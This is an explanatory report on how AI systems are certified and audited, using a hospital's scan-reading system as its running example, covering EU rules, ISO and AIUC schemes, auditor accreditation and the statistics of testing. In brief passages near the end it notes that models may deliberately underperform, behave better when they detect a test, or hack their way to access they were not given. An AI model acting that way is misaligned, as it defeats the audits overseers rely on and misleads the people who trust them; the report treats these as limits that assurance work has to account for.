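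The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The EU postponed them in its 2026 amendments, partly because the European standards were late. As of December 2026, no company has to put a high-risk system through this assessment yet.

The assessment will cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy must be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, but the Act does not set a minimum. The provider must declare the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

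A provider that assesses itself checks its own quality management and technical documents against the EU AI Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The mark is then only the company's own claim that it has met the Act's requirements, though the company can face penalties if the claim is false. Nobody outside the company need have examined the system, but a job applicant who sees the mark on a hiring tool could easily assume that an independent inspector had approved it.

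If a biometric system goes to a notified body, the body reviews the same two things and can demand more tests or run its own. It gets access to the trained model only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking. The certificate lasts up to four years, or up to five for AI in regulated products, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

The examiners will have to work out much of the method themselves. In their review of research on AI audits, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) find that the Act gives little guidance on how to carry out the audits it calls for. They add that it is unclear how much a company can modify another developer's AI before it takes on legal duties of its own. The scan company could face that question if it built its product on such a model.

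The EU's rules on medical devices already require an outside examiner, called a notified body, for most diagnostic software. The notified body reviews the company's clinical evaluation, which must show from clinical data that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This certificate comes closest to certifying performance of all the documents the hospital might receive. But the notified body mostly judges evidence that the company has collected, and it assesses whether the device is good enough for its stated purpose, which is a lower standard than being better than a doctor.

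### Reports on frontier models

A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, does not need a conformity assessment under the Act unless somebody turns it into a high-risk system. Outside evidence about these models comes mainly from published evaluations, like those by METR and Apollo.

Such an evaluation covers a particular model, or a company's use of its models, over a short period. The evaluators usually choose their own questions, and often their own threshold for concern. They may run tests, read transcripts and interview staff. They then publish their findings with reasons and caveats. The report has no expiry date, though the developer may replace the model within months.

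It also leaves out what other companies build with the model. If the scan company uses an evaluated model to draft letters, the hospital learns very little about whether the letters are correct from a finding that the model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. This focus on models is common in the field. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the full system.

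### What the hospital may believe

Suppose the scan company now has every form of assurance available to it: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a clean Type 2 SOC 2 report, AIUC-1 certification for the whole agent, a medical-device certificate, and a published report by outside evaluators on the model that drafts its letters. The hospital may reasonably believe the following, allowing for the usual chance that an examiner made a mistake.

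| Sentence | Support |
|---|---|
| "The company had a working system for managing the risks of its AI when the auditors last visited." | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| "Its controls over patients' data worked during the period the accountant examined." | SOC 2 |
| "The agent, in the version tested, resisted the attacks well enough to meet the standard." | AIUC-1 |
| "A notified body accepted the clinical evidence that the system is fit for its stated purpose." | Medical-device certificate |
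| "The model that drafts the letters behaved as the evaluators describe, in their tests." | Published evaluation |

None of these documents supports the sentences that the hospital's doctors would most like to know about:

- "The system reads scans better than our doctors do."
- "It will be as accurate on our machines and our patients as it was in the company's trials."
- "When it disagrees with a doctor, it is more likely to be right."
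- "The version we use next spring will be as good as the one the examiners saw."

The company could support the claim about doctors with a good trial. Suppose the system and a group of doctors each read scans from the same 2,000 patients, and biopsies or later check-ups show that 100 of the patients had cancer. The system flagged 94 of the 100 and the doctors flagged 85. An auditor who has never read a scan could check those counts, because the biopsies and check-ups show which patients had cancer.

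Even so, the trial would not show whether to trust the system or the doctors when they disagree. Suppose the system caught 12 cancers that the doctors missed, and the doctors caught 3 that the system missed. Among the 1,900 patients without cancer, the system alone raised 60 false alarms and the doctors alone raised 40. That makes 115 disagreements. The system was right in 12 + 40 = 52 of them, or 45%, even though it found more cancers.

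The system "outperforms" the doctors only if finding nine more cancers is worth twenty more false alarms. Most hospitals would probably think so, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to another scan. But somebody has to make that choice before anyone can certify the result, and a certificate worded only as "better than doctors" would hide that choice.

The hospital also has to connect the system to its own scanners, records and staff. Davis and colleagues argue that finding faults in a whole system requires testing the whole system. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.

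Audits like that are still rare in AI. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with audits of how AI systems fit with other components and their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method without applying an existing one. At the hospital, the scan reader might correctly flag a tumour but send the warning to an inbox that nobody checks. The company's certificates would all still be valid, and the hospital would have to find the fault itself.

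## What must a firm show before it may audit AI?

In most places, anybody can start a company and sell AI audits. So the hospital considering the scan reader should look up the firms that signed its certificates as well as read the certificates. Some firms will have gone through a long examination themselves, while others may have only a good reputation. The examinations mostly cover auditing skill and knowledge of AI. Few cover the work the AI does, which in this case is finding tumours.

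### How an accreditor examines a certifier

Certifiers can apply to a national accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Some apply to several. BSI (2026), a British certification company, announced in March that it was the first to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor.

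ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) sets out the American procedure. The certifier first sends evidence that it meets the main requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and pays a non-refundable fee. It then applies for accreditation for a particular standard. ANAB checks that it has competent assessors of its own available, announces the application on its website and takes comments for 30 days.

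Next, ANAB's assessors compare the certifier's documents with the requirements and examine its office, in person or remotely. They might open the file on one auditor and ask why the certifier thought that person fit to audit that client.

The most demanding step is the witnessed audit. ANAB sends one assessor for each auditor the certifier has on the job, and they watch a real audit from beginning to end. At the scan company, an assessor might watch the auditor ask for the latest release's test results and see whether the auditor notices that nobody approved those results. If a client refuses to let ANAB watch, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or remove ANAB's symbol from it. The client cannot avoid this by moving to another ANAB-accredited certifier.

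An assessor can check auditors much better by watching them work than by reading their CVs. But if the test set for an AI that reads scans contains hardly any small, early tumours, and neither the auditor nor the assessor knows why that matters, both will think the audit is sound. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) can add technical experts to its assessment team, which would help if they knew the field.

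Accreditation lasts up to five years, with at least one office assessment and one witnessed audit every year. If ANAB suspends a certifier for a standard, the certifier may not issue new accredited certificates for it, and ANAB publishes the suspension. If ANAB withdraws the accreditation, the certifier must also withdraw the accredited certificates it has already issued, which a certifier with hundreds of clients would have good reason to avoid.

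These requirements apply only to certifiers that seek accreditation. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, a Canadian certifier, warns buyers about cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, because nobody independent has checked those firms' competence or impartiality. The warning is reasonable, although Costa's firm is accredited and competes with them.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the extra requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. The main one is ISO/IEC 42006, but accreditors began approving certifiers before it was published. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Canada's accreditor approved MHM Advisory while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reports that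 a pilot had given the accreditor enough evidence to set its expectations, and that the certifier was moving to the final version.

ISO requires every auditor to know about AI, management systems and auditing, and to be able to apply that knowledge. The team as a whole must also understand risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias and machine learning methods. It must be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if several hospitals complained about missed tumours, the team should be able to work out whether the fault lay in the company's testing, its data or its handling of complaints.

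There is no common exam. The certifier has to demonstrate each auditor's knowledge through qualifications, training and up-to-date records of professional development and, where applicable, audits that another competent auditor has witnessed. ISO also sets some minimums:

| Background | Minimum for each auditor |
|---|---|
| Education | University level, or equivalent training |
| Work in IT or data protection | Four years, full-time |
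| Work related to AI systems | One year |
| Training in auditing | 24 hours |
| Practice in auditing management systems | Ten days or three audits, within the past five years |

The one-year minimum is short. Someone could meet it by working on customer-service chatbots and then join the scan company's audit, provided that others on the team knew about image recognition. The team leader would normally have trained under someone who had completed at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period lasting until the end of 2027, three information security audits can replace the AI audits.

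### Knowing the client's field

ISO requires some knowledge of the client's field, but the minimums do not include any work in it. Each auditor must know the general terminology, practices, processes, technologies and risks of the client's business sector. The team must also cover the "technical area" of the audit, which can be a branch of AI, such as image recognition, an application, such as healthcare, or a combination.

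That choice gives the certifier a lot of discretion. If it defines the scan company's technical area as image recognition, it could probably staff the whole audit with people who have never worked in medicine, as long as they have read enough about hospitals. The certifier also decides how much auditors must know about each subject. An accreditor could object that the criteria require too little, but it would need some idea of what auditors who knew more would find.

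This is defensible for a certificate about management, because the auditor does not have to judge the readings. But a radiologist on the team would ask better questions about the tests. They would know that small tumours are the hardest to find and that old scanners produce poorer images, and might ask for the results on both. These questions would be useful even if the system read scans better than the radiologist.

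The Canadian pilot suggests another way to bring in that knowledge. It found that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general, and that higher-risk uses need an additional scheme for the sector, with testable criteria and rules for sampling. Sartoretto cites food safety and the tracking of timber from certified forests as precedents. A scheme for chest scans might specify how many scans to test, from which machines, and how to confirm who had cancer. Radiologists would write it once, and auditors who knew less medicine could apply it. But the scheme would cover only the faults its writers had thought of, and a new kind of system may fail in new ways.

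ISO's rules on independence leave much less to the certifier's judgement. A certifier may not advise a certification client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. It can point out room for improvement but can't recommend a specific solution. An outsider with access to the contracts and invoices could check most of this, but it takes someone with medical knowledge to judge whether an auditor knows enough about medicine.

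ISO also sensibly requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit adequately without it, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

### When the owner of the standard approves the examiners

AIUC runs its own accreditation for AIUC-1. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor, and Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind have since joined it. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, meaning that its witness audit is under way, and expects full accreditation when that audit is complete. AIUC has borrowed the witness audit from ANAB, and it is the most useful part of ANAB's method.

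Sensiba says the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the attacks and, according to Schellman's announcement, issues the certificate. This division of work is practical because an accounting firm can take part without first learning how to attack an AI agent. Neither firm's announcement mentions any need to know the field in which the agent is used, such as medicine or law.

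The owner of a standard has good reasons to choose its examiners. It knows what each requirement is for and can notice when two auditors interpret one differently. AIUC also updates its standard every quarter, and a separate accreditor might struggle to keep up. The arrangement is common in cybersecurity. The payment card industry's standards council writes the rules for protecting card data and approves the assessors, including Schellman.

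The drawback is that the auditors depend on AIUC. If Schellman thought AIUC's tests were too easy, it would have to tell the company that runs the tests, issues the certificates and can end Schellman's approval. If it thought ISO/IEC 42001 was too weak, it could complain to ISO without risking its accreditation, which comes from ANAB. AIUC's insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because a standard that few agents can meet would bring in few customers.

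AIUC's approval is thus decent evidence that an auditor understands AIUC-1, but weaker evidence that the auditor would speak up if AIUC-1 missed something important.

### Notified bodies in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a firm that wants to act as a notified body applies to its country's notifying authority, with an accreditation certificate if it has one. If the authority approves, it tells the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object, or two months if the firm relied on other evidence instead of accreditation. The Commission publishes a list of notified bodies.

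A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must always have enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements. It can use outside experts, but it must be competent enough to evaluate their work. This is a good rule, because a firm that knows nothing about a subject can't tell whether it has hired the right expert.

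"Types of AI system" seems to refer to expertise in AI rather than in the field where the AI is used. For biometric systems the two may be close in practice, since someone who understands face recognition systems probably also understands the task of recognising faces. For the other listed uses, such as hiring, the provider assesses itself, so the Act does not require an outside examiner.

Medical device certification is the clearest case of a scheme that requires auditors to know the field. EU law requires the notified bodies that assess devices to have people with clinical expertise who can challenge a manufacturer's clinical data. Of the firms that signed the scan company's documents, the notified body is the most likely to have a doctor working on the assessment.

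### New rules in California, Virginia and Britain

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organisation" (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", which the law does not define. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods.

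The agency must set up working groups to help with the criteria, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The companies will therefore have a say in who is qualified to examine them. That may be hard to avoid, since many of the people who best understand these systems work at those companies.

Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. Nobody has to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done under the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Under an earlier version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Dropping this presumption made the designation less valuable but also limited the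 damage an unskilled verifier could do.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill bars unregistered firms only from auditing the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition describes it more broadly, as a ban on all AI audits by unregistered firms. Under the bill's text, the ban would probably cover an audit of whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, because another California law requires developers to comply with theirs, but it probably wouldn't cover a voluntary test of what a model can do.

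A firm can register without taking an exam. It supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, the standards it applies, and the basis for any claims about how accurate its methods are. The state must publish a notice saying that registration is not an endorsement.

Still, AB 1405 comes closer than most schemes to requiring skill in the AI's field. The people on an audit must together have "any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter and scope". For an AI that reads medical scans, that could well mean a radiologist. But the firm itself decides what expertise is necessary, and the state would normally review that decision only after a complaint. Complaints seem unlikely, because a client with a clean report has little reason to make one and outsiders can't easily tell that an expert was missing.

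The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on competence and independence if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. So accountants would judge whether an accounting firm's team understood the AI.

Lawmakers softened the bill's independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only during the audit. The law also tells auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency they find. This helps the client, but an auditor who returned the next year might be checking its own suggestions. A certifier that described such measures to an ISO/IEC 42001 client could also break ISO's rule against recommending specific solutions.

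A Virginia bill would originally have let verification organisations apply to the state's IT agency for a licence, according to the summary in VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but lawmakers turned it into a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) told the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for such organisations was feasible, and to look at licensing only if it recommended a framework. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provided $25,000 for the work. One of the commission's tasks was to consider whether there are measurable indicators of AI risk, without which a licensing exam would have little to test.

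The British government has focused more on building a profession. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it promised to bring together a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI auditors need. These could later support professional certification of individuals. It also promised £11 million for new methods of assurance. A skills framework could in principle include knowledge of medicine or finance, though it would be hard for a general profession of AI auditors to cover every field in which people use AI.

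### The gap in the White House accord

The White House accord has nothing comparable. Desai criticised it for not defining a qualified assessor, and wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent reviews of assessors' work. Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties to a company before they start work, and to be accredited "where appropriate".

Schellman would benefit from such rules because it was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and the first auditor that AIUC approved. Research groups such as METR and Apollo might have to spend months on accreditation before they could compete. A rule that counted only formal credentials, which Desai does not propose, could even lower the skill of the people who examine the strongest systems.

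The criticism is valid despite the commercial interest behind it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", but California's criteria for verifiers are not due until January 2028, and its registry is due a year later. The six companies that signed the accord are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of this month, and for now they decide who is qualified.

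## When can a less skilled examiner judge a more skilled system?

How much an auditor needs to know depends on what they are certifying. An auditor who cannot find a tumour on a chest scan can still confirm that two doctors approved the latest release of a system that reads those scans, but would struggle to confirm that the system has no hidden weakness.

Most claims about an AI system fall into one of five kinds, and each calls for a different skill:

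| Kind of claim | Example from the scan company | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed a procedure | "Two doctors approved every release." | Skill in auditing, such as knowing which records to ask for |
| An output passes a check that costs less than producing it | "This week's timetable gives no two patients the same slot." | Enough knowledge to choose the right check and run it |
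| Failures are rarer than a stated rate | "The system misses fewer than 1 in 50 cancers." | Statistics, and a reliable way to recognise a miss |
| The system cannot do something | "Nobody can get the agent to reveal another patient's results." | Enough skill to bring out the ability if it exists |
| The system behaves the same when nobody is testing it | "It follows its safety rules as strictly in hospitals as it did in our tests." | A test that the system cannot tell from real use, or a dependable way to read its inner workings |

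Claims about procedure are the easiest for an outsider to check. Verma and colleagues point out that people can audit a system whose workings nobody can explain, as long as they have documents, logs and data to follow. Poor records are the usual obstacle, because many AI developers regard documentation as slow and optional. Even good records show only that the company followed the procedure, not whether the procedure was useful.

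### Answers that are cheap to check

Some work is much harder to do than to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. An examiner can certify an answer like that without knowing how the system found it.

Mathematical proofs can now work this way too. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with Lean versions of the proofs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. Lattices are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers use them to build codes that should withstand future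 quantum computers.

An auditor who had never heard of a lattice could run Lean on these proofs and truthfully report that they were valid. But Lean checks a proof against a formal statement of the theorem, and somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. The two can differ in small ways. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A reader who didn't know this could easily misunderstand a statement containing subtraction.

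According to Martin, Anthropic says only AI models have compared its formal statements with the papers. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo makes a similar point on a blog about software and public trust. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that formal correctness does not make a proof equivalent to every published claim. This limits what an auditor could sign after running the software, though it doesn't cast doubt on the proofs.

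Most people who rely on cryptography instead wanted to know whether ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards based on lattices, were still safe. This matters because ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare.

The main paper describes how a quantum computer could attack certain structured lattices much faster than cryptographers had thought possible, if the lattices are large enough. Size matters because a method that is faster on large lattices can be slower on small ones. Suppose one removal firm charges £10 a box and another charges £1 million plus £1 a box. The second firm is provably cheaper for any job above about 111,000 boxes, but somebody with 256 boxes would pay £2,560 to the first firm and just over £1 million to the second.

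Working out how the new attack affected current standards required cryptographers. Several members of a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), saw the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which already need far more than anyone can perform. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the weakest versions.

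The attack gains its advantage as the size of each structured component, *n*, increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more components. Ryan (2026) adds in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that several other settings strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, so cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards' keys.

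CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. No proof checker could have supplied these judgements about the resources an attack needs, future research and prudence. CIRG's experts themselves had help from AI models in optimising the attack and estimating the resources it needs.

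An earlier result shows how quickly an easy check can reach its limit. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic estimates that the attack reduces the work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

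A sceptic can test a claimed key-recovery attack by generating a fresh key, so that nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, and seeing whether the attack recovers it. For HAWK-512, the estimated computation needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still too much for anybody to run, so the sceptic has to follow the reasoning behind the estimate or trust somebody who can.

### Counting failures

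Many useful claims are about how often a system goes wrong. To check such a claim, the examiner needs *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer or observed outcome that doesn't depend on trusting the system. The biopsies and later check-ups in the scan company's trial are an example. The remaining question is how many cases the examiner has to score.

Suppose a system fails at a rate *p*, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, how high could *p* be before that result became too lucky to believe? With the usual limit of 5%, the answer comes from:

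(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the statistical *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 at the same confidence level, the tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

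These numbers grow quickly when the important cases are rare. To claim that its system missed fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancers, the scan company would need about 3,000 confirmed cancers and no misses. In its trial, 1 patient in 20 had cancer, so it would have to follow about 60,000 patients.

The arithmetic also depends on the examiner recognising every failure. If the examiner recognises only a fraction *r* of them, the rule of three applies to the rate of recognised failures, *r* × *p*, so the bound on *p* becomes 3 ÷ (*r* × *n*). An examiner who spots half the failures needs 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. If nobody knows *r*, the trials give no bound on *p*. The skill gap therefore affects the bound through *r*, which may be close to 1 for cancers that biopsies later confirm but could be very low for subtle errors in a long legal argument.

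The trials also have to resemble real use. A hospital can learn little about deliberate attacks from a failure rate measured on ordinary patients, because an attacker looks for questions that make the system fail.

The independence of test questions is easy to overlook. If a tester makes 30,000 questions by rewording 300 questions a hundred times each, they may provide little more evidence than 300 trials. The bound on the failure rate would then be closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000.

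An auditor with modest knowledge can certify a failure rate for a very capable system, but only if the rate is not too low, the outcomes are clear and the test cases are realistic. Customers often care most about very low rates for serious failures, and these are the hardest to support.

### What the system can't do, and what it does unobserved

Showing that a system cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can, because no number of failed attempts rules out a later success. If a tester asks an AI agent for another patient's results in fifty ways and never gets them, a more skilled tester may still get them on the first attempt.

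Cryptographers have long worked with claims like this. Nobody has proved that ML-KEM is unbreakable, but people trust it because many skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on the attackers' skill, so a stronger attacker can change the assessment, as Claude did with HAWK. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. It treats Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices, and the supportive results in the other papers, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure.

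An auditor could ask how skilled an AI system's testers were, how long they had, and how much access they were given. "We found no way to make it do this" is stronger evidence if the testers were experts who had a month and full access than if they were generalists who had an afternoon. But a system more capable than its testers may have abilities they don't know how to bring out, and it may deliberately perform below its ability.

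Some claims of this kind take less skill to check because they concern the system's access rather than its ability. If the scan company's agent has no connection to the payroll system, it can't change anyone's salary. Someone with ordinary IT skills can usually check whether a connection exists. The claim becomes harder to check if the agent is good enough at hacking to create its own connection.

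Certifying that a system behaves the same when nobody is testing it is even harder, because every observation the auditor makes is a kind of test. Restaurant critics deal with a similar problem by booking under false names, which works because the kitchen can't tell them from other diners. Some AI models, however, detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, even 30,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

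### What a clean report is worth

For claims like these, the examiner may be unable to give a failure rate and may only be able to report that the examination found no serious fault. The value of that report depends mostly on the detection rate, the chance that the examination would have found a serious fault if there was one.

Suppose that before any examination, 20% of systems of a certain type have a serious fault. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are faulty and 800 are sound. Suppose also that examiners raise a false alarm about 5% of the sound ones, which leaves 760 sound systems with a clean report. The rest depends on how many of the 200 faulty systems the examiners miss:

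| Detection rate | Faulty systems with a clean report | All clean reports | Chance of a fault despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 780 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 860 | 11.6% |
| 20% | 160 | 920 | 17.4% |

This is Bayes' rule in whole numbers. In general, if *f* is the share of faulty systems, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate:

chance of a fault after a clean report = *f*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

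A clean report from the best of these examiners cuts the chance of a fault from one in five to about one in forty. A clean report from the worst leaves it at more than one in six, so the customer learns almost nothing from the examination they paid for. If an examiner's detection rate were 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, a clean report would leave the chance of a fault at exactly 20%.

Alarms also become less reliable as the detection rate falls. At a detection rate of 90%, the examiners raise 220 alarms, of which 180 are justified. At 20%, they raise 80 and half are false, which would give companies a reasonable excuse to dispute every one.

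The three reports could look identical, since a clean report rarely includes the examiner's detection rate. The examiner usually doesn't know it either. Researchers have measured detection rates in a few experiments by planting faults in AI systems, but a buyer usually has to judge the examiner by other means.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Philosophers have long asked how a less skilled person can judge a more skilled one. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who hears two experts disagree can decide which to trust without first becoming an expert. He thinks a novice can often do better than the blind trust that some philosophers had considered unavoidable. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings,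 the experts' interests, and their track records.

A novice can learn only a limited amount from experts' arguments. These arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, meaning ones a novice can't tell are true or false, and a novice often can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion either. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, which is some evidence of greater expertise. But Goldman warns that quick and smooth answers can come from good coaching. This warning seems even more important for chatbots, which can be fluent on any subject. Some researchers hope to make arguments more informative by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

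A crowd of experts who agree may also be worth less than it appears. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, a thousand followers add nothing. Suppose expert X has endorsed a claim and then expert Y endorses it too. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that Y's agreement adds support only if:

P(Y agrees, given that X does and the claim is true) > P(Y agrees, given that X does and the claim is false)

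Y can fail this test without always agreeing with X. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's opinion gives no further information to someone who already knows X's.

The same reasoning applies to certificates. A clean report from the examiners with a 50% detection rate leaves an 11.6% chance of a serious fault. If a second firm with the same detection and false alarm rates examines the system independently and also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6.5%. If the second firm uses the same tests and has the same blind spots, the chance stays at 11.6%. A buyer who sees two certificates will probably assume the examinations were independent. Agreement between two AI models deserves similar suspicion if the models learned from much the same data.

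Evidence about interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference can help a novice who knows nothing about cancer detect a lack of independence, but not a lack of competence, because it doesn't show which researchers were more skilled.

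Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check an expert's claim later, even if they couldn't judge it when it was made. In 2001 hardly anyone could tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns what.

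A customer who doesn't know which repair will fix a broken air conditioner can also judge the result by feeling whether the air is cold afterwards. When a problem has thousands of possible answers, someone is unlikely to guess the right one by luck. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves can train others and vouch for them, so one good track record can support trust in many people.

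Goldman calls the overall result mixed, since novices often can't get hold of a track record. Jurors, for example, can't research the witnesses. Using the other kinds of evidence well can also take some expertise. A hospital may not know which credentials matter in AI testing, or whether two evaluators' methods are independent.

### When the auditor hires a specialist

Financial auditors regularly have to check things they lack the expertise to judge. An accountant who audits a jeweller probably can't tell a diamond from a good imitation, and so hires a gemmologist. The international standard for using such experts is ISA 620. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 620* (2009), the British and Irish version, also mentions experts who estimate oil reserves and insurance liabilities.

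Under this standard, the auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, whatever the expert concluded. The auditor has to assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and understand the field well enough to set the expert's task and evaluate the results. Evaluating the results includes judging whether the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, and considering the expert's main assumptions and methods and whether the underlying data are relevant, complete and accurate.

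Most of the accountant's checks on the gemmologist's work take no skill with diamonds. The accountant can confirm that the gemmologist valued the stones that are in the safe, compare the values with published prices, and redo the sums. If the result contradicts the sales records, the accountant can ask a second gemmologist. If the problem remains, the accountant may have to qualify the audit opinion. A clean report is normally not allowed to mention the expert, so readers can't see how much of it depends on the gemmologist's judgement.

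The American rule is similar. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, auditors should assess a specialist's professional licence, experience and reputation, and any ties to the company. They should not use a specialist who lacks sufficient skill, and they should review the work more thoroughly when it matters more to their conclusion or the risk of error is higher. According to CFO Dive, the PCAOB's view is that auditors need not repeat a specialist's work or check that it fits every technical aspect of the field.

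AS 1210 doesn't apply to specialists in information technology, because the PCAOB regards that field as part of auditing. A radiologist would clearly count as an outside specialist, but an AI engineer might come under the general rules on supervising an audit team. AS 1210 and ISA 620 both concern financial audits, so they can serve only as a model for most AI certificates.

ISAE 3000, the assurance standard that accountants can use for AI, has its own version of these rules, which will soon become stricter. The board that writes the standard has added an explicit ban on using an expert who lacks the necessary competence or has conflicts of interest that are too serious, effective for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). The board notes that ethical rules may also forbid using an expert whose competence the auditor can't determine. An accounting firm that took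 on one of the White House accord companies under ISAE 3000 later this month would have to follow the new rule.

That is a sensible answer to the worry that an ignorant auditor will hire an ignorant expert and never find out. But auditors sometimes do less than the rules require. According to a summary by the accounting firm RSM, PCAOB staff have found auditors who identified a risk in a figure estimated by the company's own specialist and then failed to test the figure properly.

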